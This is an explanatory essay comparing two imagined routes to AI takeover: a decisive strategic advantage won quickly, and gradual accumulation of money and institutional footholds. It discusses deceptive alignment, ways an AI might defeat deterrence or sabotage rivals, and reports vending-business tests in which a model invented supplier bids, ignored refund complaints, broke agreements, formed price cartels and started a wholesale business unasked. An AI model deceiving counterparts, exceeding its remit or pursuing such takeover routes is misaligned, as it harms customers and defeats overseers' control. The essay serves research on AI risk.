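# Decisive Strategic Advantage and Gradual Economic Accumulation as Routes to AI Takeover

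## The two routes and what separates them

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over society's main decisions, against human wishes, and people cannot reverse it. None has ever happened, and researchers who study long-run AI risks disagree about how likely one is and what it would look like. Some expect a single AI system to become so capable that no government or army could resist it. Others expect AI systems to acquire money, customers and positions inside institutions, mostly by steps that the law allows or that nobody bothers to stop, until people can no longer remove them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), a survey of expert statements, found both views among people who expect humanity to lose control: a sudden hostile takeover by a system that had seemed cooperative, and a slow ceding of control as AI systems replace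 people in economic, political and social roles.

In a takeover, AI systems gain power and people lose it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks what must be true of the world for the first to cause the second, since AI systems could gain power without people losing it. For example, an AI system could run most of the world's shipping and still stop whenever a port authority told it to.

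The condition about reversal matters just as much, and official definitions differ on it. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares the definitions of "loss of control" that governments and expert bodies use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for the possibility that people regain control, while the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, both describe a situation with no clear path to regaining it. The paper grades incidents by severity (how many people an incident affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). A takeover has to be persistent, but it need not kill anyone. An AI failure that blacked out a continent for a week would be severe, but it would not be a takeover, because it would end.

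### Why an AI system might seek power

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes other senses of "alignment". In the literature on takeover, a system counts as misaligned if it works towards undesirable effects in the real world, so a chatbot that is merely rude may not qualify.

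The argument that a misaligned system would seek power rests on two theses that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made standard and that Kasirzadeh (2024) restates in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence and its final goals are independent, so greater intelligence doesn't guarantee a decent goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals share many useful sub-goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. In one of her examples, which originated with the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, a machine whose only task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers for the proof. It would need neither malice nor consciousness to do this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) rejects the common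 misconception that consciousness is necessary, because training can produce strategic behaviour whether or not the system strategises as a human does.

Such a system would also benefit from hiding its goal. As long as people can retrain it or switch it off, good behaviour serves the goal better than open defiance. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. It makes early detection harder because the system has a reason to suppress the signs that people would look for.

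The strength of this argument is disputed. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call it the "Problem of Power-Seeking" and say its conclusion holds under certain assumptions. An obvious one is that the system has long-range goals. A translation program whose goal ends with the current page has little use for power. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and, in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, found little reason to be highly confident either that the existential risk from power-seeking AI is large or that there is none.

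Even if the argument succeeds, it leaves the route open. Weapons are useful for almost any goal, and so is money.

### The routes in outline

Suppose a company sets its best AI system to work on AI research. The system finds improvements, the improved version finds more, and each round takes less time than the one before. This self-accelerating progress is called an intelligence explosion. Within months the system can plan, hack and design machines better than any state can. It has a goal its developers never intended, and it has followed instructions only because it could not yet win a fight. One night it disables the communications of the major armies and locks its developers out of the data centres it runs on. After that nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls this position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other means large enough for its holder to dominate the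 world.

In gradual economic accumulation, AI systems improve steadily without any of them leaping ahead, and they spread because they cost less than people. A bank might let one approve its loans, a ministry might hand procurement to another, and a city might have a third collect its taxes, while firms managed by AI buy up firms that still pay human managers. Each of these positions is an institutional foothold, a place inside a firm, market or government on which others come to depend. Some of the systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and they use their profits and contracts to protect their positions. When a parliament finally votes to remove them, it learns that doing so would stop wages, pensions and food deliveries within the week.

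Gradual disempowerment, a related idea, is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, without any AI needing to plan it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the best-known version, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, as a drift in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests. Takeover through accumulation also requires AI systems to use their footholds to keep and extend their power. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" risk differs from both because it ends in the collapse of society and leaves no AI in charge.

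### Four questions that come apart

As usually described, the two routes differ in four ways, which are easy to mistake for a single difference.

| Question | Decisive strategic advantage, as usually told | Gradual economic accumulation, as usually told |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does AI capability grow? | Explosively | Steadily |
| How fast does power change hands? | In days or months | Over years |
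| By what means? | Force, or the threat of it | Purchase and dependence |
| How many systems take power? | One | Many |

The growth of AI capability depends on research. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), developers had not reached full recursive self-improvement by August 2026. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, though developers were putting parts of the self-improvement loop in place. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, concedes that closing the loop might raise the risk of humans losing control. Closing it would not settle how fast capability grows. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses the extreme case, in which modelled capability becomes infinite at a finite date. This is harder to achieve than recent economics-style models would suggest, because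 the time for each trip around the feedback loop has to fall rapidly towards zero. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching such a date.

An AI system's power may not grow at the same pace as research. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) breaks the path from a rapid rise in intelligence to a fast catastrophe into six conditions that must all hold. It sets separate thresholds for intelligence, knowledge, control, competence and supremacy, and some of the transitions are fast while others are slow. A system can acquire both the knowledge and the control quickly if decisive leverage is purely digital. If a device capable of catastrophe already exists behind a narrow authorisation, most of what the system needs is already in place. But if the system needs new physical technology, it has to test that technology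 in the world, which takes time, so the fast route fails however intelligent the system is.

An AI system's capabilities could grow explosively even if it becomes entrenched slowly. For example, a system might become superhuman at engineering within a month. It could not conquer anyone with designs alone, but it could license them and take shares in the factories that use them. After fifteen years, it might be a supplier that no industry can replace.

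Gradual progress can also lead to a decisive strategic advantage, as Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. By a soft takeoff he means something like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, which is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew an important step in the argument, about how easily a leader keeps its lead, and he now thinks the outcome is less likely. It remains a coherent possibility, and Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, had already separated the question of takeoff speed from that of decisive advantage. A reply in the discussion under Kokotajlo's review describes a simpler case with no front-runner, in which powerful AI systems decide the time has come to defect, form a coalition and launch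 a coup. The coup might take only a day, even if their abilities had grown gradually for decades.

A large lead in capability does not have to end in war. Kokotajlo's review describes a corporation, already controlled by AIs that it built or bought, taking over the United States government through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery". Conversely, an AI system that got rich through ordinary trade could pay for drones and for people to guard its data centres, so the last stage of its takeover would look military.

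*The polarity problem draft* distinguishes outcomes by the number of systems involved. In a unipolar outcome a single superintelligence shapes the future, and in a multipolar one several do so by cooperating or competing. The draft suggests that disempowerment is less likely with several. They offer people less protection, however, if they share an unintended goal or find it easier to bargain with one another than with us. The number of systems does not follow from the speed either. One system could build a payments monopoly over thirty years, and ten could pass human ability within a few months of one another because their developers copy one another's methods. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats a jump in capability, the growth rate of the world economy afterwards, and the spread of capability among comparable systems as separate outputs.

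### Point of no return and warning time

The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer undo an AI's hold on power. It can pass long before anyone would say that an AI rules. In the sketch of gradual accumulation above, the parliament votes too late. The point of no return may have come years earlier, when the last payment system under human management closed.

Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that forecasters should date a takeover by this moment, though he defines it more widely, as the day when people who work on AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He gives three examples:

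- A superhuman system is still in confinement, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals will soon release their own.
- Weak AI systems throughout the economy earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown.
- AI persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that governments cannot take the danger seriously.

Only the example of the weak but profitable systems comes close to meeting the narrower definition, because in the other two examples no AI yet holds power that anyone could take away. Kokotajlo also allows that influence may decline over several years, in which case there is no single day to identify.

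A society can be in danger before that point without having lost anything. Stix and her co-authors describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have or could acquire enough access, resources and capability to cause a loss of control, but nothing has yet triggered one. They think society will probably reach this state unless it strategically manages the pressures towards wider deployment. The task would then be to prevent any trigger from causing a loss of control.

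Warning time is the time between the first reliable sign of a takeover in progress and the point of no return. It can be short even when the takeover is long. If auditors find solid evidence in 2040 and the point of no return falls in 2043, people have three years. If the evidence comes only in 2045, they have no warning, even if AI systems have been gathering power since 2020. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually and says that early detection makes timely intervention possible. That is fair, but somebody has to recognise the signs, and that is hard when an AI system that wins one tax contract after another looks much like a good contractor.

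The route matters because it affects how long people have to respond and where they can intervene. Sotala notes that if an AI could gain a decisive lead very quickly, getting its values right on the first try becomes much more important. For sudden risks, Kasirzadeh proposes central controls modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For risks that accumulate slowly, Kasirzadeh proposes many sectoral monitors that share data, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. Neither approach can replace the other, because a licence for training large models does nothing about a tax contract, and a competition authority works too slowly to stop a system that can take over in one night.

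### Why writers turn to empires

No AI takeover has happened, so writers turn to historical cases in which a small outside party came to rule a much larger society. The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are candidate examples of the route through a decisive lead, and the English East India Company's rise in Bengal is a candidate for the slow route. Amadori and colleagues quote a line from *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, that likens a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Kokotajlo described his 2019 essay as an argument by analogy to historical cases, and as at best one argument among many.

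The historical cases can also conflict with the theory. In his later review, Kokotajlo admitted some confusion because his model implied that technological leads tend to shrink as general progress speeds up, but he saw many rapid takeovers and upsets in the balance of power in history.

Jedlička criticises the gradual scenarios for a different reason. He argues that they show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, through feedback loops that only make things worse, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He uses historical analogies as a guide to recurring patterns and does not claim that AI will repeat any of them. But histories of conquest do at least record what the losing side tried and when it stopped working.

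## Decisive strategic advantage: the definition and the argument

Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage (DSA) in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as a level of "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). The definition concerns what the holder could do. Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that someone with a DSA might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail through bad luck.

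A DSA is much more than a lead. If one company's model writes a program in an hour and its rivals' models take two, the company is ahead, but it can't force anyone to obey it. Military superiority isn't enough either. The United States had far better weapons than the Taliban for twenty years and still lost the war in Afghanistan. A DSA would have to work against every armed state at once.

The advantage needed to dominate the world also changes over time. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 but might not be today. Domination may also be harder than destruction, because a ruler has to be safe from existing and future attacks.

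The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 shows how hard it is to apply the definition even with hindsight. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly rebuilding its stock of bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, that its air defences might have stopped the bombers, and that Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Grace added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group inside it would have found world domination much harder.

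*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog essay, proposes a test that is easier to apply. An actor has a DSA if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and if it would plausibly be willing to do so. Bostrom, by contrast, kept the ability separate from the will to use it. Under the willingness condition, a weapon that would kill almost everyone could give a DSA to a terrorist group but not to a democracy. The condition changes little for a misaligned AI, since the worry is that it would have no scruples about using what it has.

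### Enough to do damage, not to rule

*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) defines a weaker condition, a major strategic advantage. Its holder has enough of an advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and at least ten million deaths, but need not be able to rule afterwards. An AI system that started a world war and lost its own data centres in it would have had a major strategic advantage but not a DSA.

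Sotala adds the term because an AI system may not wait for a DSA. Suppose two systems could each gain one if they prepared for long enough. The longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first. Each therefore has a reason to act when its overall chance of success is best, even if that chance is slim. In one of his scenarios, many weak systems turn on their developers because each expects a stronger rival to appear soon. Most fail, but they do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

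The holder of either advantage also doesn't have to be better than humans at everything. Sotala writes of "crucial capabilities", such as cyberwarfare or social manipulation, and points out that a person of ordinary intelligence who controlled a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war. So evidence that an AI system is dangerous is not by itself evidence that it is close to a DSA.

### The argument in four premises

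The case for a takeover through a DSA runs as follows:

1. One AI system, or one project, gets far ahead of all the others.
2. It can turn that lead into force, sabotage or persuasion that nobody can match.
3. It acts before anyone catches up.
4. Nuclear deterrence and the sheer size of the rest of the world do not stop it.

All four have to hold, but they are not independent. An AI system with a fifty-year technological lead would find it much easier to overcome armies and arsenals than one with a five-month lead. Most of the dispute is therefore about how large a lead anyone could get.

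### Getting far ahead

The classic reason to expect a large lead is the intelligence explosion, an idea that the statistician I. J. Good put forward in 1965.

Grace asked in the 2014 discussion why intelligence should behave differently from money. People who invest money get more money to invest, yet their wealth usually grows at a steady rate. One participant answered that improving one's own mind would be an entirely new field of investment, and that modern economic growth would look explosive to someone from a premodern society. Another said that when researchers find a new AI method, the world already has many times the computers needed to run it, so the method's first owner could scale it up at once.

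Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took a middle position in the same discussion. He agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce a DSA, especially if they surprised most of the world. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. He thought this unlikely, and without such a jump he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

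AI development since then has partly supported the doubters. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, many early writers imagined an AI built by explicit programming, like an old chess engine. It would not need lengthy training, so it could improve itself from human level to far beyond within hours or weeks. Large language models do need lengthy training, so the essay predicts that the same improvement would take months or years. Several projects could then improve rapidly at the same time, with none very far ahead.

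### Kokotajlo's argument from the industrial era

In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo accepted the gradual picture but argued that a DSA could still follow. He began with Elo ratings, which chess federations use to compare players. A player with a 400-point advantage wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that if countries were rated this way for war, the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have taken over the world of thirty years earlier. Among his examples were ironclad steamships, which had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

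He presented this as an amateur's judgement, and readers attacked it. One objected that a 1939 Germany transported to 1910 would have run out of fuel, because the economy of 1910 could not have supplied its army. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right. His comparison at least requires the technology to keep working when cut off from the economy that produced it.

If a thirty-year lead was enough in the industrial era, a proportionally shorter lead would be enough in an era of faster progress. Kokotajlo uses a speed-up of ten to a hundred times, which he took from Christiano. The lead needed would then be three years at ten times the speed, or 0.3 years (about sixteen weeks) at a hundred times.

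Kokotajlo then explained how one project could get that far ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project discovers innovations and either publishes them for everyone to use or keeps them for itself. The project with the largest private stock therefore has access to more innovations than anyone else, even if the others together discover far more. This access also helps it discover new ones slightly faster, so its lead grows.

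Kokotajlo gave two reasons why a project might keep its secrets long enough. First, leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which would not speed up ten or a hundred times along with the research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Second, a project would not have to sell its secrets to survive, because investors or a parent company could pay for it. He noted that DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year. England had tried and failed to hoard its early industrial technology, but Kokotajlo thought secrets would leak much more easily from a whole economy than from a single project. He estimated a more than 30% chance that a gradual takeoff would include one project or AI able to gain a DSA.

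Christiano's main objection was economic. A project that refuses to sell its technology gives up revenue, and in a booming economy its rivals would spend that revenue on computing power and further research. If the technology were good enough to conquer the world, its owner could do so sooner by selling products. A project also could not easily own more computing power than everyone else combined, because that would take a large fraction of the world's spending, which would require a coalition of states.

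Kokotajlo answered that hoarding only has to work for a few years, and that a company which grew rich enough to threaten everyone would attract taxes, nationalisation or imitators. But he came to accept part of Christiano's point, agreeing that if the economy grew that fast, investors who could fund the leading project one year might be relatively poor three years later. He suggested that a government could avoid this by taxing the boom to pay for a secret project. Christiano conceded that a major world power might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated.

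The argument is also harder to apply to a small AI project, because Kokotajlo based his thirty-year lead on great powers, which already made up a sizeable part of the world. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double about seventeen times to equal it. Knowing what lead a great power needs to defeat the others does little to explain how a small project would manage most of those doublings. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had conquered Mexico from a comparably tiny start.

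### The mistake

None of these objections was the one that changed his mind. In the review that he published in January 2021, Kokotajlo wrote that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead, by the number of ideas the leader has hoarded and by the time its rivals need to catch up. The relation between them is simple:

lead in years = ideas the rival still lacks ÷ ideas the rival gains per year

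Suppose a rival gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that the rival lacks, which gives the leader a three-year lead. If everyone's research then runs ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. By Kokotajlo's own reckoning, the leader needs a three-year lead for a DSA at that speed, so it must hoard 3,000 ideas. His original argument in effect assumed that the lead would still be three years after research sped up.

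A reader asked whether a DSA might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. The answer in this example is the same either way, because thirty years at the old speed corresponded to 3,000 ideas, so the leader still has to increase its 300 tenfold.

Whether the leading project can keep its lead depends on how much of its progress it makes alone. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart and accelerate equally. The distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. Similarly, a three-year lead would survive if every project kept all its discoveries to itself. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance grows slightly, while the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

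When a commenter told him that the core claim had survived, Kokotajlo agreed that a gradual takeoff could still lead to a DSA but said that his main argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, that a DSA becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread. He gave no new figure to replace the 30%, so it would be wrong to cite 30% as his current estimate.

Kokotajlo keeps much of the original argument. He still thinks that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably suffice, and that leads of this length are reasonably common. A leader can also lengthen its lead by attracting talent and investment, collecting data from more users, or lobbying for rules that keep competitors out. If a single corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thinks it would probably get a DSA. His argument therefore depends on how concentrated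 AI research becomes, and public benchmark scores are weak evidence of that.

### Why rivals may stay close

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the fullest recent case that a DSA is harder to get than people assume. They argue against the view that a state, usually the United States, should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the best humans in every cognitive task. They think there may be no single decisive step in AI progress, whereas advocates of racing tend to imagine some level of AI that beats everything below it. For example, a state with level 30 AI might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29.

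They then give reasons why a gap of fifteen levels may be hard to open. Citing Brundage and Werner, they note that additional computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, so pushing the frontier forward takes more resources than catching up with it. Followers can also train their own models on the outputs of the leader's, a technique called distillation. However, AI systems might discover more efficient training methods, each of which helps to find the next, and these discoveries need not have the same diminishing returns.

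Theft may close the gap faster than research. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. The paper refers to a five-level security scale on which only the top level protects a developer against the best-resourced state attackers. In 2025 observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes would bring them to level four. AI could eventually help defenders as well, so this estimate may not hold indefinitely.

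Stealing the leading model protects people less in an AI takeover than in a contest between states. If the model has goals its developers never intended, the stolen copy will have them too. The two governments would then be equally matched, but both would depend on a system that neither had aligned. The shared goals don't settle whether the two copies would cooperate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's answer to the intelligence explosion needs a similar adjustment. They accept that an explosion might open a large gap, but argue that it would also make people more likely to lose control of the system, and a state that has lost control of its AI has no DSA. That is a good reason for a government not to race, but not a reason to worry less about AI takeover, because the AI could gain the advantage that the state fails to hold.

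### Turning a lead into power

An AI system with a large lead in intelligence would still have to turn that lead into something that works in the world. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that a new weapon may require a great deal of power and slow physical experiments, may not fit into existing forces, and may fail when first used. Drawing on Ding and Dafoe's work on earlier general-purpose technologies, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has progressed comparatively slowly, so an AI system that designed a superior drone in an afternoon might still wait years for enough of them to be built.

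One reply is that the system may already have an organisation to work through. Sotala describes a company that takes strategic advice from an AI whose recommendations have always been right. Officially the AI only advises, but nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. With the AI's help, the company grows more powerful and quietly sabotages other AI projects, until society can no longer stop it. The AI doesn't need to acquire factories or staff, because the company already has them, but this route takes time, which the leader is supposed to be short of.

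The other way around the hardware problem is to attack computers, which requires no factory. Developers and governments already test for this ability. OpenAI's safety framework has a level called Critical for the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and the UK government's AI Security Institute runs cyber evaluations of advanced models.

A high score on such a test would support the claim that a lead in AI can be used for sabotage, but it would be far from showing a DSA, because breaking into computers is much easier than ruling the people who own them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that severe, well-targeted damage seemed difficult even for states to cause, and that few cyberattacks had had much impact even in wars involving the leading cyber powers. A high score also wouldn't show that a model could keep control of the computers it had broken into while governments disconnected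 machines and rivals fought back with their own models. It would be better evidence of movement towards Sotala's major strategic advantage, though it wouldn't establish that either.

### Acting before others catch up

A temporary advantage is worth little to an actor who hesitates until it is gone, as human governments have done. In the first years of the Cold War, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, balked at the number of people it would kill, and the United States lost its advantage without attacking.

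Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's answer that many of the things that restrain people would not restrain an artificial system. People are wary of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. A participant in Grace's discussion applied the same thought to the nuclear monopoly, arguing that a government would probably refuse a 50% chance of ruling the world if the other 50% meant destruction, whereas an AI without aversion to risk might accept. This depends on the AI's goals, since a misaligned AI that wanted above all to keep running might be more cautious than any human leader.

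*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that an actor willing to use a DSA should use the first one that works, because waiting risks letting a rival catch up and a better opportunity might never come. Amadori and colleagues say an obvious early use is to stop all other AI programmes by force, which would remove the competition that makes the advantage temporary.

Rivals can reason in the same way and strike first. Hendrycks and co-authors expect states to sabotage any project that seems about to gain a DSA, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, with missiles. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the threat of sabotage a serious obstacle to a large lead but doubt that the threat would last. Better algorithms and hardware would eventually let a project do without the big, visible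 data centres that make good targets. Improved security might also rule out covert sabotage and leave missiles as the only threat. Deterrence also works only if outsiders can see how far a project has got, which is hard with software and harder if the system is hiding what it can do.

### Nuclear deterrence and the size of the world

Nuclear deterrence works because a country that suffers a first strike can still inflict unacceptable damage in return. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* breaks this into several conditions: the victim's leaders must be able and willing to retaliate, enough of their weapons must survive, and the retaliation must do harm that the attacker cares about. A DSA has to make at least one of these conditions fail.

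Specialists disagree about whether AI could prevent weapons from surviving a first strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, reviews the debate. Some analysts fear that AI could find an adversary's submarines and mobile launchers or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could thwart these efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect espionage to make any such advantage short-lived. Fearon's position seems more plausible for small leads, because the defender can adapt too, than for very large ones, because nobody can list the countermeasures to a technology that doesn't exist yet. A mistaken belief that a first strike is coming would also be dangerous, because it could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

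Retaliation deters an attacker only if it threatens harm that matters to the attacker, and this condition applies differently to an AI. An AI has no population to protect, so a threat to destroy cities might not deter it. But as long as it depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, a nuclear war would threaten its survival too, so retaliation could still deter it. Retaliation would deter it much less once it could maintain itself.

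The rest of the world also has the advantage of size. In the 2014 discussion, participants considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. Christiano pointed out that if the team became 10,000 times more productive, its output would still be a modest fraction of the world's. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. Another participant objected that the team would not have to outproduce everyone, because it could aim for a small but crucial part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what others made. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments would be far more likely to confiscate a rich firm's assets than the firm would be to rob the world.

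A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested that an AI controlling more than half of the world's output could probably win by direct military force, without any unproven technology. That would make half of world output an upper limit on what an AI would need. The real threshold would be lower if persuasion or sabotage worked, but nobody has a good way to estimate how much lower.

Kokotajlo gave a different answer to the problem of size in a comment he added to Grace's discussion years later. He suggested that a takeover might look like a third world war between human factions rather than robots fighting humans. An AI might advise one faction or manipulate events behind the scenes, and somehow be in charge when the fighting ended. Such an AI would rely on the armies and factories of people who believed they were using it, and the enemy would aim its missiles at those people rather than at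 the AI.

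## How an AI could accumulate money, market share and institutional positions

An AI that came to power through business would depend on owners, customers and suppliers who believed they were using it. It would have to earn money, keep control of that money and reinvest it faster than everyone else. Then it would have to become hard to replace and influence the rules that might restrain it, until people would no longer accept the losses from removing it. It could fail at any of these steps, and so far AI systems have mostly struggled with the first, earning money.

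### Earning money

*Project Vend*, published by Anthropic and Andon Labs, describes in detail an AI's attempt to make money. Andon Labs tests AI safety by giving AI systems small businesses to run. In 2025 the two companies put Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices, answered customers over the office messaging system and asked Andon Labs staff to fill the shelves.

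The model lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, which had become popular in the office, for less than it had paid. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, it announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

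Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the team installed newer models, let the shopkeeper see what each item had cost, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London. A second AI acting as chief executive seems to have contributed little. It approved requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The agents also remained easy to fool, so they are not yet good at holding on to power. After one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the AI chief executive, the shopkeeper announced that a human colleague had been elected the actual chief executive. The project's overseers had to take control back.

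The sums were tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven real vending machines and just over $14,000 in total sales, before costs.

Simulations allow longer tests. Epoch AI's page *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark from Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year. The agent negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and handles failed deliveries and refund requests. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000.

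The latest results come from a competitive version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on a busy street for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, which TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* calls a record. That is about 18% of the human estimate, but the comparison is rough because price-cutting among rivals leaves less money for everyone.

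How Claude Opus 5 made its money is more relevant to takeover than how much it made. It invented bids from other suppliers to get better prices and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Andon Labs counted eleven broken agreements by Claude Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising TechCrunch's report. Claude Opus 5 also set up a wholesale business without being told to, and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a similar plan by an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate, which would be an institutional foothold on a very small scale.

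These were simulations, and a model may play to win if it treats a simulation as a game. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 5 deceived less often than its other recent models in the company's own tests. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that nobody has established that models distinguish a benchmark from real business as reliably as people distinguish a video game from real life. Not every capable model behaves this way, either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors and earned less. A single case can't show that honesty caused the lower earnings, but the result is what one would expect if dishonesty were profitable.

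AI agents have done worse at running real shops than simulated ones. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April 2026 that an AI agent called Luna had received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna hired staff, found and paid decorators, and applied for a loan, but it also ordered too many scented candles. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, put the rent at $7,500 a month and the early losses at about $13,000. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after someone reminded it of a lateness policy it had written. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San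 Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's finding that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

The AI manager of a café in Stockholm has had similar trouble, ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Petersson nevertheless guessed at a business conference that AI could already replace the people who run a vending business, and could do the same at a company like Walmart in perhaps two years and in health care in perhaps five (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He sells this technology and gave no method for the guess, but he conceded that the AI performs better in simpler operations.

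An AI can fail at this step because it is incompetent or because a human controls the payments. Anthropic never let its AI shopkeeper pay suppliers directly, so it always had to check with a person before buying. Incompetence is the weaker protection, since newer models and better tools eliminated many of the first shop's losses within months, but a human check also lasts only as long as people think it is worth the delay.

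### Holding what it earns

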